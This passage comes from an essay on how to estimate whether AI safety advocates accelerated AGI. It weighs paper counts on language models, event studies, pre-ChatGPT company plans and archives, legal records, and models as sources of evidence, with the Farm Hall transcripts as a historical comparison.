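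Publications are easier to count. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) covers nearly 17,000 papers on language models posted online between January 2018 and September 2023. The share of first authors who had never posted a paper in natural language processing rose from 41% in 2022 to 50% in 2023. By mid-2023, about one in eight new papers in computer science and statistics was about language models.

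The newcomers mostly applied language models to their own fields, such as software engineering and security, while experienced authors worked more on improving and understanding the models. The share of papers on applications, such as those of ChatGPT, rose from 0.9% to 7%. If Habryka is right that work on applications does only a tenth as much for AGI as direct research, the newcomers sped up AGI much less than the same number of people doing direct research would have.

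Paper counts may also miss work at the companies closest to AGI. Movva and colleagues found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta produced 19.3% of the papers before 2023 but 13% in 2023. These companies may have done less basic research or kept more of it secret, so their paper count could fall while their work was speeding up. The search terms included "ChatGPT", "GPT-4" and "LLaMA", which made some growth in 2023 certain. The comparison is also between whole periods, so it can't separate ChatGPT's effect from GPT-4's. Weekly counts could at least show what happened in the 15 weeks between the two releases.

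An event study that covers a short period excludes most other causes but misses slow reactions, such as a data centre that takes two years to build. A longer period includes the data centre, but also the effects of GPT-4, cheaper chips and other developments. Event studies are therefore good at measuring the first reaction to ChatGPT but poor at measuring its effect on when AGI arrives.

Most of what safety advocates did is also too small for this method to detect. Nobody could see the effect of a $10-million-a-year grant, or of an introduction at a conference, in national investment figures.

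### Plans that people wrote down at the time

Documents written before ChatGPT are free of hindsight, and they can show what other people were about to do. The most useful would be DeepMind's list of the investors it approached in 2010, with their replies, and Google's 2019 and 2020 plans for training language models. The investor list and replies would narrow down p and d in the chain. Google's plans could replace Cottier's guess about when DeepMind and Google would have scaled up without GPT-3.

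The history of the atomic bomb shows how much such records can settle. Scientists in the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In 1945 the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. The news of Hiroshima astonished the prisoners, whose own project had not produced a working reactor. The British government released the transcripts in 1992. Together with the German project's papers, they show that Germany was very unlikely to have had a bomb soon after the Americans.

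No AI company is likely to publish its equivalent soon. Lawsuits have made some documents public, including Altman's 2015 emails to Musk, but lawyers ask for whatever helps their case, and nobody has yet gone to court over who sped up AI. Sworn testimony has the same limitation. Unlike people on Twitter, witnesses face penalties for lying and have to answer an opponent's questions, but they still forget things and have interests to protect. A historian could interview the same people about the missing dates while most of them are alive.

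A memo showing that Google intended to train a model like GPT-3 by the end of 2020 would be strong evidence that GPT-3 was replaceable, but not proof, because companies abandon projects and miss deadlines. The absence of such a plan would be even weaker evidence that GPT-3 wasn't replaceable, because a company can change its mind in a week once a rival succeeds.

### Where to start

Archives could resolve the most uncertainty, so a researcher with limited time should begin there. In the Thiel example, if records fixed p and d exactly, the believer's answer would be only four times the doubter's, instead of nearly 19 times. Event studies come next for anything since 2022, because they can measure how quickly money and people moved. The history of science could provide actual frequencies to use instead of a general feeling about replaceability, if someone collects them for AI.

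Models rank lower because researchers can use them to work out what a theory of AI progress implies, but not to show that the theory is correct. They are still the only one of these methods that deals directly with catch-up. Expert judgement should fill the remaining gaps, and the causal chain should combine all the results.

No one can observe when AGI would have arrived without safety advocates. When AGI arrives, people will know the actual date, but they will still have to estimate the other date to calculate the difference.
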